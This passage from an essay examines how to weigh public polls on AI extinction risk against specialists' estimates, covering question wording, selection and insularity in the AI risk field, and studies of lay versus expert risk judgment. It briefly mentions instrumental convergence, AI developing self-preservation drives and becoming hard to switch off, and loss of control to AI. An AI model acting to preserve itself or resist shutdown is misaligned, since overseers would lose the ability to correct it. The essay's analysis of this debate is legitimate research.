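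Another weakness of limiting people to three causes is that a popular answer can crowd out AI. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, which makes Republicans look more worried. But 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. In the October 2026 ABC poll, where the question was about AI alone, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. Some of that reversal reflects a real change in opinion. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

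That divergence is a reason for caution. Liberals and conservatives face the same chance of catastrophe, so at most one group's change can match the change in the danger. Supporters of each party may be following their own politicians. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning the development of superintelligence.

Some respondents also agree with almost any alarming statement. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of these, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. The answers about aliens make it hard to treat all of AI's 44% as considered estimates, though the gap between the two figures suggests that many people did distinguish a real technology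 from science fiction.

Answers to broad and narrow questions in the same poll are also inconsistent. Forty-three percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Nuclear extinction is one way the human race could end, so at least as many people should be concerned about the general event. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the broader event that includes it. A vivid cause gives people something to imagine. In early 2026, 41% were concerned about an unnamed "technology" ending the human race. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should be concerned about technology as about AI, yet 46% were concerned about AI in 2023.

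Many of YouGov's questions measure concern rather than probability. Rethink Priorities points out that a person asked how concerned she is about extinction might answer according to how likely she thinks it is, how terrible it would be or how anxious she feels. Among YouGov's nine causes, an act of God ranked sixth by concern (42%) but third by likelihood (62%), presumably because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. AI fell from fifth by concern to just above the bottom two by likelihood. When Rethink Priorities asked about daily life, 72% of adults said they worried about AI only a little or not at all. Worry was less closely linked to a belief in extinction than to a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good.

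Some changes of wording made little difference. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, after two questions about superhuman AI and a proposed pause in development. Critics objected that those questions might have alarmed people, so YouGov's second poll moved the pause question to the end, dropped the one about superhuman AI and listed AI with eight other dangers. The share who were at least somewhat concerned stayed at 46%. It was still 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again in November, and YouGov (2025) later found that it had risen since March 2025. The results would not have been this steady if everyone had answered at random, but the overall share can stay steady while many people change their answers, and none of these polls interviewed the same people twice.

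People who think a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance will often write 1% if they have to give a whole number, so many of the large group who answered 1% in Rethink Priorities' survey may have meant practically zero. Correcting their answers would leave the median at 15%, because half the respondents would still be above it. Respondents who guessed 50% could have raised the median, and a survey can only identify them by offering a "don't know" option or asking them to explain their answers.

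What people want done about AI suggests that some of the highest answers aren't literal. In mid-September 2026, 17% told *Politico* that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that began a day later. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few thought that AI should stop completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Someone who really expected extinction would have little reason to care about winning that race. A person who gave both answers might think AI can't be stopped, or might have said "almost certainly" to express alarm. News coverage may have added to the alarm, since an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos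 poll from the same month in which 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

### Which readings of the ranking hold up

Some voters have considered an AI catastrophe and judged it improbable. Most voters in *The Argument*'s poll did not call extinction likely, and the most common estimate in Rethink Priorities' survey was about 1%. But this evidence comes from questions about likelihood, not from the ranking. The ranking would look much the same if people typically put the risk at 15%, so it can't justify the 2% in the earlier examples.

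A more defensible explanation is that voters rank AI low because it seems distant, unlikely to affect their own lives or impossible to influence by voting. The answers about personal effects and trust in the parties support this explanation. So does the demand for government action, since people who want the government to keep AI under control presumably don't think the danger is negligible.

Many voters may also have no settled estimate. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that its questions might produce pseudo-opinions, answers people make up on the spot when asked. The difference between prompted and unprompted answers is consistent with this, and so is the finding that a quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely. If most of the public has no settled estimate, specialists have no disagreement to respond to. Different descriptions can fit different voters,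 and a single average would describe few of them well.

A better survey could estimate how many of the voters who rank AI low think the risk unlikely. It would ask the same people for a ranking and a probability, and a randomly chosen half would rank the issues first. The probability question would describe the event and give a deadline, for example human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI by 2100. Respondents would choose from a scale that ran down to one in a million and included "don't know" as an ordinary answer. The Centre for the Governance of AI did part of this in its older questionnaire. It told respondents that a "global risk" meant an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population, and it assigned them to experimental groups at random.

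The survey should also include dangers whose frequency scientists can estimate from physical evidence. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* offers a suitable list of AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. If a respondent gives an asteroid impact a 15% chance of ending humanity this century, her estimate is far too high, and her 15% for AI probably means little more than that she has heard of it. A 15% estimate for AI deserves more attention if it comes from someone who gives the asteroid one in a million.

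An experiment could test why people rank AI low. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to read that experts expect dangerous systems within ten years, that experts expect them late in the century, or nothing about timing. Some respondents, also chosen at random, would read about a law that could reduce the danger. If people ranked AI higher when the danger seemed nearer or an effective law seemed possible, but gave the same probability of catastrophe, disbelief would explain little of the low ranking. If people who gave a probability of 10% or more ranked AI well above those who gave less than 1%, even after accounting for these other reasons, the ranking would contain some information about how likely people think the risk is, and the specialist could use the results to work out how much.

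Interviewing the same people again three months later would show which of them had an estimate to begin with. Someone who answers 15% in March and 1% in June, with no news in between to explain the change, probably guessed both times. Asking a smaller group to explain their answers in their own words would also help, though this takes time and money. Elsey and Moss ran their open question as a separate survey because written answers would have cost too much in their large regular one.

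## How self-selected and insular AI risk specialists are

Specialists' estimates of AI risk may mislead even if surveys measure voters' views perfectly. The people who work on AI risk aren't a random sample of those who have thought about it, and they spend much of their time reading and talking to one another. A field is self-selected if people enter it because they already hold the belief in question, and insular if they take their views and arguments mostly from one another. A field can have either fault without the other. For example, one that attracted only worried people might still study its critics closely.

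### How selection alone can produce a worried field

Suppose many people carefully examine the risk of AI catastrophe, and their probability estimates vary widely with no general tendency to err in one direction. Only those whose estimates exceed 10% think the danger serious enough to make it their job, so they become the specialists and everyone else goes back to other work.

The arithmetic is easier in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a 50% chance, about -2.2 for 10% and about -4.6 for 1%. This scale suits small probabilities. On it, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 10% to 18%, because each move roughly doubles the odds.

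Suppose the estimates of everyone who examines the question, expressed as log-odds, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of -3 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean corresponds to a probability of just under 5%, and about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 0.7% and 27%.

The specialists' cutoff, a credence of 10%, has log-odds of -2.20. That is 0.80 above the mean of -3, or 0.40 standard deviations, since the standard deviation is 2. About 34% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The average of everyone beyond a cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean, equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people beyond it. Here that is 0.368 divided by 0.344, or 1.07. The specialists' average log-odds are therefore 2.14 above the mean, or -0.86, which is a probability of about 30%.

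A group with an average estimate of 5% has therefore produced a field with an average estimate of 30%, even though nobody reasoned badly. The result depends heavily on how worried people have to be before they join.

| Credence needed to join | Share of people who join | Field's average credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 9% |
| 5% | 49% | 20% |
| 10% | 34% | 30% |
| 20% | 21% | 44% |
| 50% | 7% | 71% |

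With a cutoff of 5%, the field's average would be 20%, the same as our specialist's own estimate. Actual specialists have given similar figures. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median probability of 30% that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what people intended. The model can produce such figures whether or not AI is dangerous, but a real danger would also produce high figures, so the match doesn't show that selection is the cause.

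People don't join the field at a fixed cutoff. Some take a job in AI safety because they think even a 1% risk is intolerable, and others who put the risk at 40% stay in unrelated jobs. Both weaken the selection effect. The effect would also be weaker if opinion varied less. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the 10% cutoff would give a field average of only 16%. But opinion about AI extinction seems to vary much more than the model assumes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster's estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding those who answered zero.

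Selection also makes a field look united. In the model, the standard deviation among specialists is only about 1.07, roughly half the original 2, because no one at the low end becomes a specialist. The tournament included 15 experts on existential risk in general, whose estimates of AI extinction by 2100 were closer together than those of the other groups, though they still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. An outsider could easily take such agreement for a consensus reached through argument. But the group is small, and shared knowledge could also explain why the experts' estimates were close.

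How far a specialist should discount her field's estimate depends on why people's initial estimates differed. If the differences were chance errors, those who joined the field are mostly people who overestimated the risk, and the best estimate is the 5% average of everyone who considered it. But some people may be better than others at noticing this kind of danger early. If so, they would join first, and the field's 30% could be closer to the truth than 5%.

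When the institute scored the tournament's near-term questions, it found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This is some evidence against the idea that the worried experts have unusual foresight, but it gives no reason to think them worse judges than their calmer colleagues. The specialist should probably correct somewhat for selection, but a full correction to 5% would assume that all the disagreement was error.

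The 5% in the model is the average credence of people who have examined the question. Most voters haven't, so none of this moves her estimate toward theirs.

### Philosophers of religion

Lewis discounted the agreement of philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to take up the subject. The effect he suspected is very large. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers completed in 2020. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who chose between theism and atheism, 78% chose theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Asked why the universe seems so finely suited to life, 74% of the specialists answered design, compared with 13% of the others. No other specialty in the survey differed so much from the profession.

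Most atheists would suspect that the 78% reflects believers choosing to study God, though they could take it as expert testimony from the people who know the arguments for God best. The survey can't settle whether their suspicion is right, because Bourget and Chalmers asked what philosophers believed, not what they had believed before they specialised. Bourget and Chalmers think there may be a case for giving specialists' opinions extra weight where specialising changes people's views, and less of a case where the views come first.

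De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their upbringing or religious identity as a reason for specialising, and a third mentioned philosophical interest. Seventeen had gone from belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way. If studying the arguments turned people into theists, more should have moved toward belief than away from it. Only 11 of the 85 theists in the sample had once been atheists or agnostics. Selection therefore seems to explain most of the difference in religious belief between these specialists and other philosophers.

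De Cruz's sample also has a selection problem. She recruited through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, so a philosopher who lost his faith and left the field would probably not have answered. People also misremember what shaped their beliefs, and De Cruz thinks philosophers are likely to underreport influences other than argument.

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens citing a survey of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI, without mentioning selection, to citing the PhilPapers result on philosophers of religion. The comparison has limits because parents bring children up in a religion, but few specialists grew up in households that taught them to fear AI. Most must have met the idea later and found it plausible, which is still a form of selection if only those people read further.

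A survey like De Cruz's could show whether AI risk specialists formed their estimates by studying the arguments or already held them when they entered the field. It would ask each specialist what probability they gave to catastrophe before reading the main arguments. If most went from 1% to 20%, they learned something or at least changed their minds, whereas if most began at 20%, the field mainly attracted people who already held that view.

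### Whether the unworried have missed the arguments

AI risk specialists often reply that their critics haven't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. (P(doom) is a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers. Only about 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

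Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same means, such as keeping themselves switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI "are generally overstated" (correlation -0.23). Another term was scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

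Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who read about instrumental convergence may see why an advanced system could be hard to switch off, and start to worry. But familiarity and worry would be correlated even if reading never changed anyone's mind, because people who already find runaway AI frightening may read enough to learn the terms, and people who find the idea silly are less likely to read about it.

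The relationship is weak, since a correlation of -0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field's questions also measured vocabulary more than understanding. Half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, although most of them didn't know the term. The worried respondents also had a gap in their knowledge, as they knew slightly less about empirical machine learning.

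Field also ran an experiment that removed selection by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on people's beliefs. That is some evidence against learning as the explanation for specialists' views, but each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. An experiment that small would detect only a large effect, and it can't show what months of study would do.

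Long arguments can filter their audience even when everyone reads in good faith. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post, quotes a model of this by the economist Philip Trammell. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who aren't persuaded stop there. The rest raise objections and hear another round, and the process repeats. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the first of four rounds, and that each round persuades 60% of those who hear it. Then 600 people hear the second round, 360 the third and 216 the fourth. Of the 216 who hear the whole case, about 130, or 60%, believe it. If all 1,000 had heard all four rounds, and each round had still persuaded 60%, only 13% would have accepted every step.

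The filter also gives believers a false sense of security. Suppose a sceptic leaves because she rejects the second round of arguments. Everyone who hears the fourth round will think her objection mistaken, since anyone who shared it has also left. Believers can then truthfully say that most people who know the arguments accept them, and that nearly everyone who has heard the answer to a critic's objection thinks the objection is wrong. Another LessWrong user whom Noosphere89 quotes adds that a movement with one very implausible early step may face fewer informed critics of its later steps, because that step has already driven them away.

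Noosphere89 concludes that people can get only limited evidence from arguments. But Raemon, a LessWrong user who commented on the post, became more worried about AI risk after four years of reading critics' replies, because the critics didn't seem to understand the main points. He had distrusted the complicated case for AI risk at first because clever arguments might have persuaded him of something false. Reading critics is a good check, and a person who skips it has much less reason for confidence. But it works best for someone who hasn't yet accepted the early steps of the argument, because objections to those steps look weakest to people who already accept them.

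### Eighty hours of argument

Trammell's model suggests that a better test is to have sceptics hear the whole case. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

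The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so these sceptics didn't disagree because they were ignorant of the case for concern. Specialists therefore can't claim that every informed person who hears the full case ends up worried.

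The project doesn't show what someone new to the question would conclude, however, because the institute recruited people who already disagreed strongly. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Each group had already been selected in its own way. The two groups also agreed more than the figures suggest. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which billions of people lived under the control of AI would not count. When the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

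Participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was what METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would report about systems acting on their own. Even the answer to this question would, on average, have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The deeper differences were about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A field whose case rests on such arguments will probably attract people who trust them, and years of study would not correct for that selection.

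Some of the movement toward the middle had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They reasoned that public concern makes a catastrophe less likely because governments respond to it. If a specialist agrees, the public's low ranking of AI is a reason to raise her estimate rather than lower it. It is hard to judge how large this effect is, since most Americans want the government to control AI but few vote on the issue.

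### Where specialists get their views

For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative questions about 2030 was whether their own peers would have changed their minds about AI risk by then. The institute thought the most likely reason was sensible, since if trusted peers changed their minds, that would suggest they had learned something surprising. But if everyone waits for everyone else to change their minds first, a group can keep a mistaken view for a long time.

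The clearest evidence of deference among people close to the field concerns AI timelines, or forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post, urges people who haven't formed their own forecast to say whose they have adopted, and suggests doing the same in discussions of catastrophe. The post also advertised a survey. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered it, listing the people they deferred to most. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher known for a long report on timelines.

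This is less deference than a critic might expect, and the person who posted the results had expected fewer independent views. But people who had worked out their own forecasts may have been more willing to answer, and some of the people whom respondents named probably deferred to Cotra in turn. One reader admitted that a forecast that felt like his own owed a great deal to the dates given by Cotra and another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, and that he would have given their forecasts less weight if he were seeing them for the first time. The survey also covered forum users in general, not just specialists, and it asked about dates rather than how dangerous AI is.

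Deference matters because shared errors don't cancel as the independent errors of Lewis's thermometers did. If the errors of any two guessers have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred guesses has about 46% of the error of a single guess, instead of 10%, and more guesses can't bring it below about 45%. A specialist who learns that a hundred colleagues share her view should therefore count them as a handful of independent opinions at most, and perhaps far fewer.

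A forecaster commenting on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that to avoid "deference cascades" he usually gives probabilities close to the ones he would hold without deferring to anybody. He adds that his views come from talking to many different people, so it is hard to separate his own opinion from theirs.

Insularity can also affect which arguments specialists hear. The researcher Stefan Schubert remarks on LessWrong that people who expect AI to matter less also tend to take less part in the debate about it, which makes them less visible to those who expect it to matter more. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has little reason to rebut takeover scenarios, so the most common form of disagreement may be the one that specialists read least. Schubert also thinks the debate suffers somewhat from what he calls sleepwalk bias, which means underestimating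 how strongly people will react to dangers they can see coming. If he is right, the scenarios that circulate within the field would make catastrophe seem too likely.

Money may narrow the range of arguments too. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the study of existential risk for its methods and its narrow base. It notes that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, though not all of it for existential ones, and $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. When one organisation pays for so much of a field, researchers may avoid conclusions that they expect it to dislike, even if it never asks them to. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish the paper and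 whether funders in the effective altruism movement would turn away from them. Fear of losing funding could by itself keep criticism out of print, though it is not evidence that a funder would have withdrawn the money.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's values. In the later version of *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that it is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk as the loss of an enormously valuable future and rests on ethical assumptions that most people don't share. A reader who had worked on these risks for five or six years replied that he had never felt drawn to such ideas and saw the subject as the extreme end of ordinary risk research. The dispute affects which outcomes count as catastrophes, and so how much of a specialist's 20% estimate covers outcomes that an ordinary voter would recognise as disasters. It has less bearing on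 the chance that AI kills everyone, which would be a catastrophe on nearly any set of values.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the same community for relying heavily on blog posts and reports that have not been peer reviewed. In 2021, when he had to give a number, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Commenters on LessWrong were incredulous, but the figure wouldn't have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. His estimate may be far too low, but people who find it bizarre have evidently had little contact with the skilled forecasters who agree with him.

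Insularity makes a field's errors last longer and makes agreement among specialists weaker evidence than it seems. It doesn't by itself show whether their estimates are too high or too low. Insularity combined with self-selection is worse, because if selection makes a field's initial estimates too high, insularity keeps them there.

### Selection among everyone else

Specialists can point out that the groups they are supposed to learn from are also self-selected. A forecaster who came to believe that AI might well destroy humanity may have left general forecasting to work on the problem. In the earlier model, once everyone above 10% has joined the field, the average credence among everyone else is about 1.6%. A survey would then find specialists at 30% and everyone else below 2%, although the average among all the people who had examined the question was 5%. Both groups' figures would be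 wrong, and a specialist who adopted the outsiders' average would revise too far.

This reply depends on how many people left. If only one in ten of the forecasters with estimates above 10% had joined the field, the average among the rest would be about 4.4%, only slightly below 5%, while the field's average would still be 30%. A small field can therefore be very unrepresentative without much changing the group it drew from. AI risk specialists are few, so worried forecasters leaving can't explain much of the gap unless superforecasters left in large numbers, and there is no sign that they did.

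The self-selection argument is stronger for people who develop AI. Someone who expects advanced AI to end in disaster is less likely to spend a career making it more capable, so the people who build it should be more optimistic than everyone who considered doing so. A field of optimists will also share reassuring arguments and take little interest in alarming ones. The selection isn't complete, since some people have joined AI companies because they were worried and wanted careful developers to lead. But it is a good reason to doubt that confident developers are a neutral standard for judging the specialists.

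Some people, including Hinton and Bengio, changed their minds about AI risk, which selection by people's first opinions can't explain. Their testimony is more useful than that of someone who was worried from the start. But Trammell's filter still applies to them, because it selects people whom the arguments persuaded, even if by accident. De Cruz could compare philosophers who had gained a belief with those who had lost one. To judge the converts in AI risk fairly, we would need the same comparison, including people who read the arguments, were unconvinced and never joined the field. A survey of specialists can't reach those people.

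## How accurate lay judgments of risk are, and how they change with information

Few voters have heard the arguments for AI risk in any detail, and fewer have heard the replies. Their judgment could still deserve weight if people can estimate the size of a danger without knowing much about it. Psychologists have tested that ability since the 1970s on dangers that appear in official statistics. There is little evidence on whether people's estimates of AI risk improve once they learn more.

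### Judged and actual causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. Some participants saw two causes at a time and chose the one that killed more people each year. University students chose correctly 71% of the time and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants didn't reliably pick the right cause unless it killed more than twice as many people as the other.

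Other participants estimated the number of deaths directly. The estimates below come from 39 people who were first told that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. They are geometric means, a kind of average that a few extreme answers don't distort much.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
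| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People got the order of causes of death broadly right, but their estimates of the number of deaths were poor. They overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones. Their estimates also varied much less than the actual death tolls. On the curve the researchers fitted, a cause that killed 1,000 people a year got an estimate only about five times as high as a cause that killed one. The ratio was about thirteen for another group, which was given a lower starting figure of 1,000 deaths from electrocution. That group also gave lower estimates for most causes, so the starting figure affected estimates for unrelated causes of death.

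If the public's percentage estimates for AI behave the same way, the typical answer might be only five to thirteen times higher when the true risk is the specialist's 20% than when it is 0.02%, even though the first risk is a thousand times the second. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%. Nobody knows how the public's answers to this question relate to the truth, so the specialist can't work back from that 15% to the real risk.

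These participants overestimated rare causes of death, although specialists sometimes explain the public's calm about AI by saying that people neglect rare disasters. If the same tendency to overestimate rare risks affects polls about AI, the public's stated probabilities are more likely to be too high than too low.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also noticed that people gave higher estimates for dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, than for equally common but less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and asthma. They suspected that news coverage was responsible. A local newspaper had reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. They then warned 30 new participants about the influence of vivid memories and publicity and asked them to resist it. Their estimates were no more accurate than those of 22 participants who got no warning.

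The 1978 finding about dramatic deaths has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data alongside later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic deaths too much attention in all three countries, but people overestimated them more than quiet ones only in the 1978 data. People's answers followed the deaths they could recall among their friends, relatives and acquaintances. Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so his result doesn't affect the finding that their numerical estimates vary too little.

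If people judge a danger by what has happened to those around them, films about hostile robots may distort their estimates of AI risk less than one would expect. But nobody knows anyone who died in an AI catastrophe, and that would be true whether the risk was large or negligible. Pachur's finding therefore somewhat supports the argument that the public would be equally calm in either case. However, the finding comes from questions about familiar causes of death, and Pachur acknowledges that the media may still affect how worried people feel.

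### Whether experts judge risk better

Many psychologists have assumed that experts estimate risks more accurately than the public. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, trace this belief to a single study from 1985, in which 15 experts and three lay groups rated the riskiness of 30 hazards, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with the number of people each hazard killed per year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Wright and colleagues object that the experts apparently took "risk" to mean yearly deaths, while lay people may have been thinking about whether a danger was voluntary or controllable. They also doubt that anyone could be an expert on hazards as different as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans.

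*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts' judgments were more accurate than the public's, or even different from them. This is only weak evidence that the two groups are equally accurate, because hardly any of the studies measured accuracy, and most only compared the groups' opinions.

In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) gave life insurance underwriters and university students the same questions about deadly events. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. They were better at judging how many times deadlier one event was than another, but the students were as good at estimating the probabilities directly. Both groups ranked the events well, but overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated the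 ratios between those chances.

Poor feedback may explain why underwriters, whose job is to judge the risk of death, had only a small margin. According to the 2009 chapter, they seldom learn whether a judgment was right, since a customer who was a bad risk may die twenty years later. Their firms assess trainees by how closely their judgments match those of senior staff. This kind of training can make a profession very consistent without making it accurate. AI risk specialists are in a similar position if they judge newcomers' estimates partly by whether respected colleagues share them.

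Superforecasters do get feedback, and it seems to help. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute put 200 questions with short deadlines to superforecasters and several hundred members of the public, as part of a test for AI systems called ForecastBench. The superforecasters' median forecasts were more accurate, though the public's were much better than blind guesses. In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters thought an AI disaster far short of extinction was twice as likely by 2050 as the public did. If the superforecasters are right, the public is underestimating this risk, but nobody can fully score the forecasts until 2050.

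### Dangers with no record

Wright and colleagues use "learnability" to mean how much a person can improve at a kind of judgment through experience. Weather forecasters, who have plenty of data and daily feedback, are very good at estimating the probability of rain. When hazardous events happen rarely or never, experts get little or no feedback, and Wright and colleagues expect them to do about as badly as everyone else. Their example is BSE, or mad cow disease. In the early 1990s, British politicians quoted expert predictions to reassure people about eating beef, but the predictions turned out to be a poor guide to how many people would die.

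A specialist's years of study may justify giving her estimate less extra weight than she might expect. But the evidence for this comes from tasks that researchers could score, and applying it to tasks that nobody can score is an extrapolation. The specialist also gets feedback when she predicts how new models will behave.

Breaking the estimate into steps may help less than one would hope. Multiplying the chance of losing control by the chance that governments fail to contain the damage keeps a specialist's estimates consistent, but when Wright and others tested this method in the 1980s, the calculated probabilities were no more accurate than the ones people gave directly. Errors in the same direction at each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention experiments in which breaking a question up did improve people's estimates. Their example is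 the number of Americans killed on the roads, which people can work out from the population and the number of trips each person makes, whereas an AI risk specialist has no such familiar quantities to use.

The smallpox row in the table is a reason for caution about public estimates of unprecedented events. Participants thought smallpox killed 88 Americans a year, when it killed none. The public may be overestimating in the same way when it gives AI extinction a probability well above zero. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected in 1978 that the biases they had found might be even stronger for hazards without statistics, such as research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. That research has not since produced the disaster some scientists feared, although laboratories also adopted precautions against it.

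### A survey taken before the pandemic

Covid-19 provides a rough check on how useful rankings are. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Each respondent judged how likely five of 15 global risks were within ten years and how severe each would be. A global risk meant an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. *Appendix C* of the survey report gives the averages for all 15, with severity on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is moderate and 3 is severe.

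| Risk | Average probability within ten years | Place | Average severity | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 1st | 2.87 | 3rd |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 12th | 2.69 | 7th |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 13th | 3.04 | 1st |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | Joint last | 2.29 | 14th |

COVID-19 began spreading around the world less than two years after the 2018 ranking. It killed millions of people and disrupted the lives of far more than a tenth of humanity. Anyone who had used the ranking to decide which dangers to take less seriously would have included infectious disease, which ranked only two places above AI.

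Yet the same people thought a serious epidemic as likely as not, which doesn't suggest complacency. Infectious disease was only 19 percentage points below the top of the list, because respondents gave nearly every risk a probability of about a half. In their chapter *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe note that the averages imply about eight of the 15 global risks would happen within a decade. They think people may have anchored on the middle answer, a band from 40% to 60%, and warn readers not to take the percentages literally.

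We also chose this test with hindsight, looking back at infectious disease because the pandemic happened. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, tied with AI for last place and has not caused a comparable disaster so far. A single event can't show whether 50% was too high or too low, or that low-ranked risks are usually the ones to worry about.

Elites did no better than the public. Zhang and Dafoe compared their respondents with nearly 1,000 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum for its 2018 report. Both groups considered extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks the most likely risks, and weapons of mass destruction the most severe. Infectious disease was not in the Forum's top five for either likelihood or severity that year. In the January 2020 report, when the COVID-19 virus was already circulating in China, infectious disease ranked tenth for severity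 and was not among the ten most likely risks. The people who had been warning of a pandemic were specialists in infectious disease.

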